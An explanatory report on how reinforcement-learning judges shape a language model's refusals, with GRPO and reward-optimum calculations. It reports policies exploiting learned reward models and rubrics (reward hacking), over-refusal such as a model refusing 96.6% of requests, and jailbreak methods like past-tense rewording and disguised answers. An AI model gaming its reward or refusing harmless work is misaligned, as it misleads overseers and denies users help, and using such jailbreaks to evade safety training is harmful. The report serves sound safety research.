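# How far reinforcement learning can teach a language model to refuse harm that its judge does not recognize

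## How reinforcement learning trains a model to refuse

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of writing. After this stage, the model has little tendency to refuse requests, so developers then train it further, in a phase called post-training, to be an assistant that answers most requests and refuses some. Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods used in post-training. The model writes several answers to a request, an automated scorer grades them, and the training process updates the model to make the higher-graded answers more likely.

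The policy is the model being trained, and a rollout is an answer it samples for grading. Researchers variously call the scorer a reward model, critic, verifier, guard, or autograder. This report uses "judge" for all of them.

### The training loop

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with eight billion parameters, on a pool of 12,000 prompts. Of these, 40% were harmful requests, 30% were harmless requests close to the borderline, and 30% were ordinary instructions. At each step, the training program drew 32 prompts from the pool, and the model sampled eight answers to each. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it computes.

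The judge then scored all 256 answers. In the main runs the judge was Jev, a commercial service that takes the prompt, the answer and one fixed yes/no question, and returns the probability of a yes. For harmful prompts, the question was whether the answer meaningfully helps cause harm, and the reward was one minus that probability. For other prompts, the question was whether the answer declined or deflected the request, so refusing lowered the reward. Finally, the update made the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely. The cycle ran 300 times, using 76,800 answers in total.

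The policy has to produce refusals in its own sampling, since nobody writes them for it in this loop, and training makes them more likely when they score well. The score is also the only way anyone's idea of harm reaches the policy during the run, so gaps in the judge might limit what the training can teach.

In supervised training, by contrast, people or another model write good answers, including refusals, and the model learns to reproduce them token by token. According to *GPT-Red*, an OpenAI paper by Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), supervised training needs complete demonstrations and gives the model a starting tendency towards desirable behavior, while reinforcement learning needs only the malicious prompts and reinforces whatever proper behavior appears. Laboratories often use both, one after the other. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah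 and colleagues (2025), describes the sequence that OpenAI used for GPT-5. A reasoning model received each prompt together with the relevant written safety policy and produced a line of reasoning and an answer. Even this supervised stage relied on a judge, which removed the unsafe answers. The model in training then learned to give the remaining answers to the prompt without the policy text, and reinforcement learning followed.

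### Kinds of judge, and what each one reads

By 2022 the standard judge was a reward model trained on human comparisons. Google's *Gemma* (2024) gives a compact account of the method. Human raters saw pairs of answers and chose the better one, and the developers fitted a scoring function under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It ties the scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ to the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$:

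$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a reward model of this sort ranks answers to the same prompt. It has no fixed score above which an answer counts as safe.

Training has since come to rely less on human labels, though it still uses them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, takes every reward in its human-preference stage from a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. Its developers used the prompts from an older human-labeled dataset but not the labels. They rejected several other prompt collections because the reward model could not score the answers reliably, so the judge's abilities also affected which prompts they used for training.

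AI feedback replaces the human rater with a language model that follows written principles. Lee and colleagues trace it to Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward of this kind for GPT-5. Each category of risky request has its own written specification, and one scorer rates how well an answer complies with it, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. Another scorer rates helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the two scores are multiplied to give the reward. A fully compliant answer with a helpfulness of 0.2 gets a reward of 0.2. One that declines the dangerous part and offers something useful might get 0.8, and a seriously harmful answer gets 0 no matter how useful it would be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 likewise describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution,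 though the company still uses crowd workers to choose between answers.

Other judges break the verdict into smaller checks. *RUBAS* (2026) studies safety training for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Its baseline is a rule-based reward that depends on three yes/no facts: whether the agent used any tool, whether all the tools it used were on a safe list, and whether it refused. On a harmful prompt, the agent earns reward only if it refuses and uses no tools. A rubric is a looser list of criteria that a language model checks one at a time. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) combines a model of human preferences with a prompted critic that grades by rubric. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) treats the weaknesses of rubrics as a safety matter because their use as rewards has spread quickly, and a policy trained on a rubric moves towards whatever answer satisfies it, even if the answer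 is dishonest.

Guard classifiers are content moderation models that label prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Developers usually train them to filter a chatbot's traffic and then reuse them as judges. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one with a third label, Controversial, for cases that reasonable safety policies treat differently. The simplest reward based on this classifier is 1 if it labels both the trained model's reasoning and its final answer Safe, and 0 otherwise.

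A general language model with a suitable prompt can do the same job. The critic in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) identifies the type of violation and marks the text that contains it. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), the judge reads the full record of an agent's actions and reasoning, and compares rollouts in pairs instead of scoring each one. With four rollouts per task, there are six pairs, and the judge picks the safer and more useful rollout in each.

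Finally, some rewards come from programs that check an answer exactly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used them for mathematics, where a program can compare the final result with the known one, and for code, which either passes its tests or fails them. DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models during long training. Harm cannot be checked this way, so for safety they used a learned model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. They used rewards from learned models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because they had found that using them for longer could lead the policy to exploit them.

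The judges also differ in how much of the policy's output they receive. DeepSeek's safety model reads both the reasoning and the answer, while its helpfulness model reads only the final summary. OpenAI's scorers for GPT-5 read the prompt and the final answer. A judge cannot penalize content it does not receive, even if it would have recognized that content as harmful.

### The group comparison in GRPO

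A raw score does not tell the update much. A reward of 0.7 is good news if the policy's other answers to the same prompt earned 0.3, and bad news if they earned 0.9. Older methods trained another network, often as large as the policy, to predict the reward the policy should expect. DeepSeek's *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper approach, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which has since become common in safety training. It samples a group of $G$ answers to one prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer $i$, meaning how strongly the update pushes towards or away from it, is

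$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, $\mu$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the policy gives eight answers to a harmful request: six refusals with reward 1 and two harmful answers with reward 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, so each refusal gets an advantage of +0.58 and each harmful answer gets −1.73. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so a polite opening sentence in a harmful answer is penalized as much as the dangerous detail that follows it.

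If all eight answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) To avoid such prompts, the Qwen team sampled eight answers to each harmful prompt before training and dropped the prompts whose answers their classifier labeled all safe or all unsafe.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to groups in which nearly every answer gets the same verdict. In a group of eight, a harmful answer gets an advantage of −1 if four of the answers are harmful, but −2.65 if the other seven are refusals. Training therefore pushes harder against a rare failure than a common one, provided the judge catches it.

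GRPO limits how much one batch of answers can change the policy. For each token, it computes the ratio between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that generated the answer. Once the advantage has pushed that ratio past a set range, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the objective. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers per question, *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, and Lee and colleagues used 8.

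### The penalty for drifting from the starting model

Left to chase reward alone, a policy can wander into strange text that happens to score well. Most recipes therefore charge it for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised training. The charge is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Older methods subtracted it from the reward. GRPO subtracts it from the training objective instead, as $\beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ a coefficient that the developer chooses. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence at each token from the ratio $\rho$ of the reference model's probability to the policy's:

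$$\rho - \log \rho - 1$$

The estimate is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise. It is about 0.31 for a token whose probability has halved. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* and Lee and colleagues both used 0.001, which reduces the penalty for that token to about 0.0003. This is small compared with advantages of around 1. *DeepSeek-R1* loosened the restraint further by replacing the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer measured change from the original model. Some recent recipes, such as the one for mathematical reasoning in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leave the penalty out.

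### Missed harm, false alarms and the measures of success

A safety judge can pass a harmful answer as safe, which is missed harm, or label a harmless answer harmful, which is a false alarm. The usual statistical terms for these errors can be confusing because they depend on which verdict counts as "positive". If the judge is a detector of harm, missed harm is a false negative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term in this sense for a safety critic that approves a dangerous medical recommendation, and Anthropic likewise calls the blocking of a legitimate use a false positive. But if "positive" means that an answer has passed the check, as is natural for a program that verifies solutions, a false positive is a bad answer that got through. A "false positive rate" in a paper on judges can therefore be compared with other rates only once its definition is known.

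Developers can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. Qwen's simplest reward counts Controversial answers as unsafe. Lee and colleagues measured their runs with a larger version of the same classifier and counted Controversial answers as safe, because they wanted to track only clear harm.

The corresponding fault in the policy is over-refusal, which Anthropic defined in June 2026 as refusing harmless requests. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) reports that it often results from existing safety training. It can happen even if the judge never raises a false alarm, because a policy can maximize a reward for safety alone by refusing everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives an example. When the guard classifier's verdict was the only reward, the refusal rate of a four-billion-parameter model (with its visible reasoning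 switched off) rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The team then added a helpfulness score and capped the reward at −10 for unsafe answers and at −5 for refusals, even refusals of harmful requests. The refusal rate fell to 5.3%, while WildGuard, a separate guard classifier, still rated 98.1% of answers safe. By WildGuard's ratings, nearly all the earlier refusals had been unnecessary, since the policy could have answered safely. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) instead uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts.

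The usual measure for harmful requests is the attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer. A judge decides which answers are harmful, so the judge's errors affect the rate. Wallace and colleagues count a test case as a success if at least one attack on it works, so their rate rises with the number of attempts. Lee and colleagues took one answer to each of 300 requests from HarmBench, a public test set with its own classifier. Two runs that rewarded both helpfulness and safety lowered the attack success rate from 28.7% to 1.7% and 3.3%. The refusal rate on harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from OR-Bench-Hard also started at 28.7%, but it rose to 42.8% in one run and fell to 22.9% in the other, although the runs differed only in their random seed.

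## Why a judge might limit what the training can teach

Suppose a policy responds to one harmful request eight times, with three refusals and five harmful answers. The judge gives a reward of 1 to each response it labels safe and 0 to each it labels harmful. The GRPO update then depends on how many of the five harmful answers the judge labels correctly.

If the judge catches all five harmful answers, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each refusal gets an advantage of +1.29 and each harmful answer gets −0.77. If the judge misses two, five answers earn a reward of 1 and the mean rises to 0.625. The refusals and the two missed harmful answers then each get an advantage of +0.77, because they earn the same reward. If the judge misses all five, every answer earns 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

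| Harmful answers caught | Advantage of refusals | Advantage of caught harm | Advantage of missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | +1.29 | −0.77 | none missed |
| 3 of 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | +0.77 |
| 0 of 5 | 0 | none caught | 0 |

The update reinforces harmful answers that the judge misses if the judge catches other harmful answers in the group, but leaves them alone if it catches none. This is because the caught answers lower the group's average, which puts the missed ones above it. The effect grows as the judge catches more of the rest of the group, and a single missed answer beside four caught ones gets +1.00.

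Groups with equal rewards are common, and *Learning When to Act or Refuse* gives them as its reason for comparing rollouts in pairs. When Lee and colleagues used yes/no rewards, 92% of the harmful-prompt groups on Llama provided no training signal. That figure does not measure missed harm, though, because a group of eight genuine refusals also earns equal rewards.

A judge that returns a probability could train the policy against harm even if it passes every harmful answer. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so shrinking the differences between them in proportion leaves the advantages unchanged. Suppose the judge passes all eight answers but gives the refusals 0.99 and the harmful answers 0.97. The advantages are again +1.29 for the refusals and −0.77 for the harmful answers, the same as if the judge had failed all five harmful answers. If the scores are swapped, the update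 pushes equally strongly towards harm. The training signal therefore depends on whether the judge ranks harmful answers below refusals, and the threshold for calling an answer safe has no effect. However, such small differences in score may reflect tone or length rather than harm.

### The best policy under a drift penalty

The group calculation describes a single update. Another derivation gives the policy that training would reach if it fully maximized reward minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on preferences without a separate reward model, sets out the standard result:

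$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the penalty coefficient. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - r/\beta$. Writing $r/\beta$ as the logarithm of an exponential turns this into the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

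For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the two answers keep their starting odds, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Suppose a policy refuses a certain request 40% of the time and answers harmfully the other 60%, with $\beta = 0.5$. If the judge catches the harm, the reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of refusal by about 7.4, and refusals rise to about 83%. If the judge misses the harm, refusals stay at 40%. If the judge also gives the harmful answer a bonus of 0.2 for helpfulness, refusals fall to about 31%.

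The same formula applies to a judge that catches only some of the harm. If the policy starts with 40% refusals, 30% harm that the judge catches and 30% harm that it misses, the shares at the optimum are about 54%, 5% and 41%. Total harm falls from 60% to 46%, but missed harm becomes more common because refusals and missed harm share the probability that caught harm loses.

A helpfulness bonus could realistically favor harmful answers when the judge misses the harm. The GPT-5 reward from Yuan and colleagues multiplies helpfulness by safety. A harmful answer that gets the full safety score and 0.9 for helpfulness earns 0.9, while a refusal with useful alternatives might earn 0.7. The helpfulness scorer gives credit for well-reasoned refusals, so the gap could also be smaller, or the refusal could score higher. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes a design that adds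 a safety score to the score of a reward model trained only for helpfulness, so a harmful answer still gets its helpfulness score if the safety part misses the harm. Lee and colleagues added their helpfulness term only on harmless prompts, which avoids the problem as long as the prompts are sorted correctly.

The effect of a small bonus depends on $\beta$. With the value of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the formula gives a refusal rate below 0.5% in the same example. Actual runs usually stop well before the optimum, so these percentages show which way training pushes the model but don't forecast its refusal rate.

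GRPO ends at a somewhat different policy from the one this formula gives. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, derived the policy at which GRPO stops changing, leaving out its limit on the size of updates. For two possible answers and very large groups, that policy depends on which answer scores higher, not on by how much. With 40% initial refusal and $\beta = 0.5$, their formula gives about 93% refusals if the judge catches the harm and 40% if the rewards are equal. If the judge misses the harm and scores the harmful answer even slightly higher, refusals fall to about 3.5%. Equal rewards therefore leave the refusal rate unchanged under both formulas, but a small bonus for the harmful answer lowers it far more under GRPO.

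### Three claims of different strength

These derivations can seem to support three claims, which need separate tests.

The weakest claim is that the judge does not directly push the model towards refusal in the judge's blind spot. This is nearly true by definition, but it can be tested without training anything. Researchers could collect answers that people label harmful and the judge passes, then compare the judge's scores for those answers with its scores for refusals to the same prompts. If the judge reliably scores the refusals higher, it does push towards refusal, and the claim is false for that judge.

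A much stronger claim is that the policy cannot improve in the judge's blind spot at all. One sound training run would refute this if the policy gave harmful responses less often on new prompts from the blind spot while the judge still passed such responses. Human labelers, or a reference judge without the same blind spot, would have to count the harmful responses. Researchers should also check harmless requests of the same kind, because a policy that refuses those more often too may have learned to avoid a topic or a language without learning anything about harm.

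The last claim is that the policy gets worse in the blind spot. Equal rewards alone do not imply this without an added condition, such as a helpfulness bonus or a group in which the judge catches part of the harm. The claim is false for a given run if missed harm as a share of all answers to harmful prompts stays level or falls.

Measuring the harm the judge misses as a share of all remaining harm would be misleading. Suppose 100 answers include 30 harmful ones that the judge catches and 30 that it misses before training, and 5 that it catches and 20 that it misses afterwards. The missed answers have grown from 50% to 80% of the harmful ones, although their number has fallen. Lee and colleagues therefore track both the share and the amount, and in most of their runs with Jev's probability as the reward, the share rose while the amount fell. A single run like that refutes the claim that the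 policy always gets worse, but it doesn't rule out the policy getting worse with a different reward or starting policy.

### One set of weights for all prompts

The argument that equal rewards lead to no improvement has a gap. The derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* assumes "a general non-parametric policy class", meaning that the policy can set its answers to each prompt independently. A proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that the objective then splits into a separate problem for each prompt, so under this assumption nothing learned on one prompt can affect another.

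A language model has no such tables. It uses one set of weights for every prompt, so an update made where the judge recognizes harm can change the policy's behavior where the judge does not. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, wrote this effect as a formula. Leaving out the terms for individual tokens, the change in the policy's output on a prompt $x$ after one small update is roughly

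$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x) \approx \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{y_i}\big[\, r(x_i, y_i)\, K(x;\, x_i, y_i) \,\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of training prompts and $r$ includes the drift penalty. $K$, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how far a change made for one training example carries over to $x$. The independent-prompt argument amounts to setting $K$ to zero between different prompts.

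Tomihari's measurements suggest that some carry-over between inputs is normal. Part of $K$ depends on how similar the model's internal features are for the two inputs. Across distinct samples, the average cosine similarity of the features (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models. But this part of the carry-over is crude. Tomihari proves that, if no two inputs have features pointing in opposing directions, it raises the sampled token more than any other in every context. If training rewards the opening words of a refusal on one prompt, those words would become more likely on many others, including harmless ones. This could produce both safer behavior in the blind spot and over-refusal elsewhere. Tomihari did not test refusals, so this is an extrapolation.

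Carry-over also happens between answers to the same prompt. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a simplified policy in which each answer $y$ has a feature vector $\phi(y)$ and a score, or logit, that determines its probability. During training, the logit changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,A(y)\,\lVert\phi(y)\rVert^2 + \sum_{z \neq y} \pi(z)\,A(z)\,\langle \phi(z), \phi(y)\rangle$$

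where $A$ is the reward minus its average. The first term is the effect of the answer's own reward, and the sum adds the effects of the other answers, weighted by their similarity to it.

The earlier group had three refusals, three caught harmful answers and two missed ones. If each kind is treated as a single answer with a feature vector of length 1, and refusals have nothing in common with harmful answers, then the missed harm's own reward pushes it up and its similarity to the caught harm pushes it down. The two effects cancel at a similarity of 0.4. Above that, training makes missed harm less favored even though the judge gave it full reward.

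Similarity can also do harm: if the features of missed harmful answers resemble those of good answers to harmless requests, rewarding helpfulness will make both more likely. *TraPO* (2025), a method for training reasoning with few labels, derives a similar formula for how updates carry over between answers in GRPO. It treats correct and incorrect answers as having nearly unrelated gradients, so an update on one barely affects the other. For safety, the corresponding question is whether refusing in the blind spot uses the same internal features as refusing where the judge detects the harm. The mathematics doesn't settle this, so only experiments can show whether the policy improves in the blind spot.

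### How a judge with few errors can produce a bad policy

Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model's good average score on a test set does not, in general, rule out a bad policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call a set of training data for the reward model safe if low average error on that data guarantees low regret for any policy that is optimal under the resulting reward model.

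The positive result is that a low enough error always suffices if the data give every possible answer some probability. But the error allowed shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest answer, and a language model can produce so many different answers that the required accuracy is out of reach.

Suppose harmful answers in some unusual style make up 0.1% of the reward model's data. If the reward model gave all of them the maximum reward instead of the minimum and was right about everything else, its average error would be only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet a policy that always answered harmful requests in that style could earn full reward. More data of the same sort does not remove the problem, because the style stays just as rare. If there are at least 100 such styles with no overlap, at least one must make up 1% of the data or less, however the developers choose the mix.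 Fluri and colleagues use this reasoning to show that sometimes no choice of data is safe at a given error level.

They also prove a version for reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty. The guarantee fails if every prompt has some bad answer that the starting policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. The reward model's scores have no upper limit, so a large enough mistaken score can outweigh the penalty. If a judge's scores must instead lie between 0 and 1, the closed-form optimum implies that its mistakes can multiply the odds between two answers by at most $e^{1/\beta}$. This limit is 7.4 for $\beta = 0.5$, but for the value of 0.001 that Lee and colleagues used, it is too large to offer any protection.

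Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a small model of the same failure. The starting policy almost always gives a good answer and occasionally one of several bad ones, which the judge mistakenly scores slightly higher. Suppose bad answers make up 1% of the output and the judge scores them 0.2 higher. Training raises their share to only about 1.5% with $\beta = 0.5$, but to 60% with $\beta = 0.04$. A check on samples from the starting policy would find the judge right 99% of the time. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret that depends on the judge's error on the labeled answers and on how well those answers cover what the optimized policy might produce, so low error helps little if the coverage is poor.

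All this describes the worst case. Fluri and colleagues call a dataset unsafe if even one bad reward model fits it well, regardless of how likely training is to produce that model. They expect deep learning to do better than the worst case and regard their results as weak evidence about current systems. Their theorems also concern a policy that has fully optimized its reward, and a run of a few hundred steps may not come close to that.

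Shang and colleagues prove, however, that if the reward is wrong only about answers that the starting policy is very unlikely to give, training on it for a limited time leads to nearly the same policy as training on the correct reward. These answers must be exponentially rarer the longer the training lasts, and the proof covers only a single prompt and the simplified policy described above. Still, it suggests that the policy will not necessarily learn to exploit every rare error in a short run. The result does not apply to a blind spot where the starting policy already gives harmful answers often, because those answers appear among the rollouts from the first step.

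## Missing prompts and missed harm as two different limits

A judge's blind spots explain only some of a trained policy's failures. The policy may also answer harmfully because its training included no similar request. In that case, the judge never scored an answer of that kind, so its accuracy made no difference. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) listed the two problems separately: reward models can misjudge answers even when people have labeled their training data correctly, and policies can perform badly in deployment "even if rewards seen during training were perfectly correct".

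This gives four combinations. In the table, a judge counts as recognizing harm if it scores harmful answers below refusals, because the update depends on that ranking.

| Similar requests in training? | Judge recognizes the harm? | What to expect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Harmful answers become rare, if the policy samples them in training | More training, or more answers per prompt |
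| No | Yes | Depends on carry-over from other prompts | Add such requests |
| Yes | No | No direct push towards refusal, and sometimes a push towards harm | Repair or replace the judge |
| No | No | Depends on carry-over from other prompts | Repair the judge, then add such requests |

Adding requests to the training set does not directly help if the judge accepts harmful answers to them, and improving the judge does not directly help with requests that never appear in training.

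Requests that are new to the policy may also be new to the judge. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public test sets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones, which is worse than guessing, while the most stable classifier lost about six points. But these classifiers were labeling prompts, and a judge used in training usually reads the answer too, which can be easier to recognize as harmful.

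Fixing either limit takes more than adding data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that more varied training data improved guard models on some unfamiliar kinds of failure but made little difference or even hurt performance on others. For missing prompts, *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains a model to treat a disguised request as it treats the direct one. The method does not need a judge to recognize harm because its target is the model's own refusal. It does not help with requests that the model answers even when asked directly.

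### The policy must also sample the answer

GRPO can only reward or penalize answers that the policy produces during training. If the policy answers a certain request harmfully 1% of the time, a group of eight answers has about an 8% chance of including a harmful one. Lee and colleagues drew 9,600 prompts in total from a pool of 12,000, so a typical prompt came up once or not at all. If the policy answered 100 similar requests from the pool eight times each, the chance of at least one harmful answer would rise above 99.9%. Prompt coverage therefore also affects which answers the judge scores.

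The policy must also sample refusals. If an attack works every time, even an accurate judge gives all eight answers the same low reward, so the policy needs supervised training on written refusals instead.

Rare harmful answers still matter after training because a user can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 20 attempts have about an 18% chance of producing at least one.

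The 2023 survey also reports that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so a long run may sample fewer kinds of answer over time. The model's starting point matters too. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* compared three learning rates for the supervised stage before reinforcement learning. The middle rate gave the best balance between safety and over-refusal, which the paper attributes to more varied answers. It measured that variety on harmless prompts, so the result is weak evidence of how often rare harmful answers appear.

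### Why a new attack need not be a blind spot

An attack, or jailbreak, is a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. It often disguises the request but not the answer. For example, a harmful request inside a story might produce plainly written instructions, which a judge can recognize however the user asked for them. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) makes this point about attacks in general and tests a detector that reads the model's internal state while it writes. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the detector cut the attack success rate from above 50% to 2% across four kinds of attack. The attacks had stopped the model from refusing, but the harm in its answers was still detectable. If the training judge can detect it too, developers can add the attack to the training prompts without changing the judge.

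Some judges have a further advantage because they receive the undisguised goal. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) gave its judges the model's answer together with the original harmful request instead of the reworded one. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) brought similar information into the training reward. Its attacker model rewrites requests already labeled harmful or harmless, and the reward adds a harmfulness score to a refusal score based on the original label. If the judge misses the harm in an answer, that answer still loses the refusal score and ranks below a refusal. But a safe, useful answer to the same request scores no higher than the harmful answer the judge missed. The design also requires developers to know the original request, which they usually won't for prompts collected from users.

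The advantage disappears when the answer is disguised. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) found that one attack worked best when it disguised both the request and the answer. A harmful answer may also contain refusal wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined a training set for guard classifiers in which all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled "unharmful". In another set, only 0.58% of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. A classifier could learn from such data that refusal wording means an answer is safe. Yu and colleagues' refusal score might also fail if the judge mistakes a harmful answer for a refusal.

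Other answers are harmful only in context. Advice on finding someone's address may be harmless by itself but dangerous if the user threatened that person earlier in the conversation. A judge that reads only the last exchange cannot detect this danger, even if nobody has disguised anything.

### Sorting a model's failures by cause

Developers can estimate how much each limit matters by examining what still goes wrong after training.

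1. Give the trained policy a wide range of harmful requests and keep every answer that is not a plain refusal. Keeping only the answers that the training judge flags would throw away all the missed harm.
2. Score each answer with the training judge, using the same inputs and question as in training. Score a refusal of the same request for comparison.
3. Have people label the answers without seeing the scores, and keep those they call harmful.
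4. Search the training prompts for requests of the same kind, considering the type of harm as well as the wording, language and format.
5. If training had similar requests and the judge ranks the harmful answer below the refusal, check the saved rollouts for harmful answers of that kind.

As an invented example, suppose people label 100 of the answers harmful, and they sort as follows.

| Invented counts | Judge recognizes the harm | Judge misses the harm |
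|---|---|---|
| Similar requests in training | 17 | 26 |
| No similar requests in training | 45 | 12 |

Of the 100 failures, 45 need new requests, 26 need a better judge, and 12 need both. Suppose that the saved rollouts contain similar harmful answers for 6 of the remaining 17 but not for the other 11. Those 6 need more training on what the judge already penalizes, and the 11 need more samples or a different starting policy. A developer who relied on the training judge to find failures would see only 62 of the 100, and missing prompts would seem to cause 73% of those while the judge would seem to cause none.

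Training has already removed much of the harm that the judge catches, so the 38 missed answers do not mean that the judge misses 38% of harm in general. The counts are also imprecise. With 100 failures, an observed share of 26% is compatible with a true share of roughly 17% to 35%.

Searching the training requests by wording could miss some that the model treats as similar. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,494 attack prompts from 32 papers by the internal activations they produced in Mistral-7B, and found that prompts that read very differently often produced similar activations. The best check on the sorting is to apply one remedy at a time. If developers add the missing requests without changing the judge, the model should fail less often on new requests like the 45, while its failure rate on those like the 26 should change much less.

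### Evidence on prompt coverage

Wei and colleagues introduced the usual name for the missing-prompt explanation, mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers more text, and more varied text, than safety training, so a model can follow requests in forms that it has never learned to refuse. They designed attacks based on this idea and on competing objectives, which are conflicts between safety and the training to follow instructions. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the prompts they tested against models including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. However, Wei and colleagues could only infer what the safety training had contained, and a judge unable to read the unusual forms could have caused the same failures.

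Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study tells us more about the cause. They reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. According to a GPT-4 judge, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1% of the direct requests, 57% after one rewording and 88% when up to 20 rewordings were allowed. Two other judges put the last figure at 65% and 73%, so all three recognized harm in most cases. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on reworded requests paired with written refusals and tested it on different harmful behaviors. When these refusals made up 5% of the fine-tuning data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but over-refusal of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. At 2% of the data, attack success was 24% and over-refusal was 6%. No judge scored answers during this training, so the improvement came from the added examples.

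More recently, *TRIDENT* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) varied the mix of prompts directly, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on sets of harmful requests paired with safe answers. A set with varied wording cut the attack success rate on AdvBench, a public test set, from 31% to 14%, while two less varied sets of the same size cut it only to 23% and 27%. Training on two categories of harm gave slightly better protection in those two but worse protection in the other twelve. Mixing six attack tactics also worked better than using one, although the mixture included tactics that appeared in the tests.

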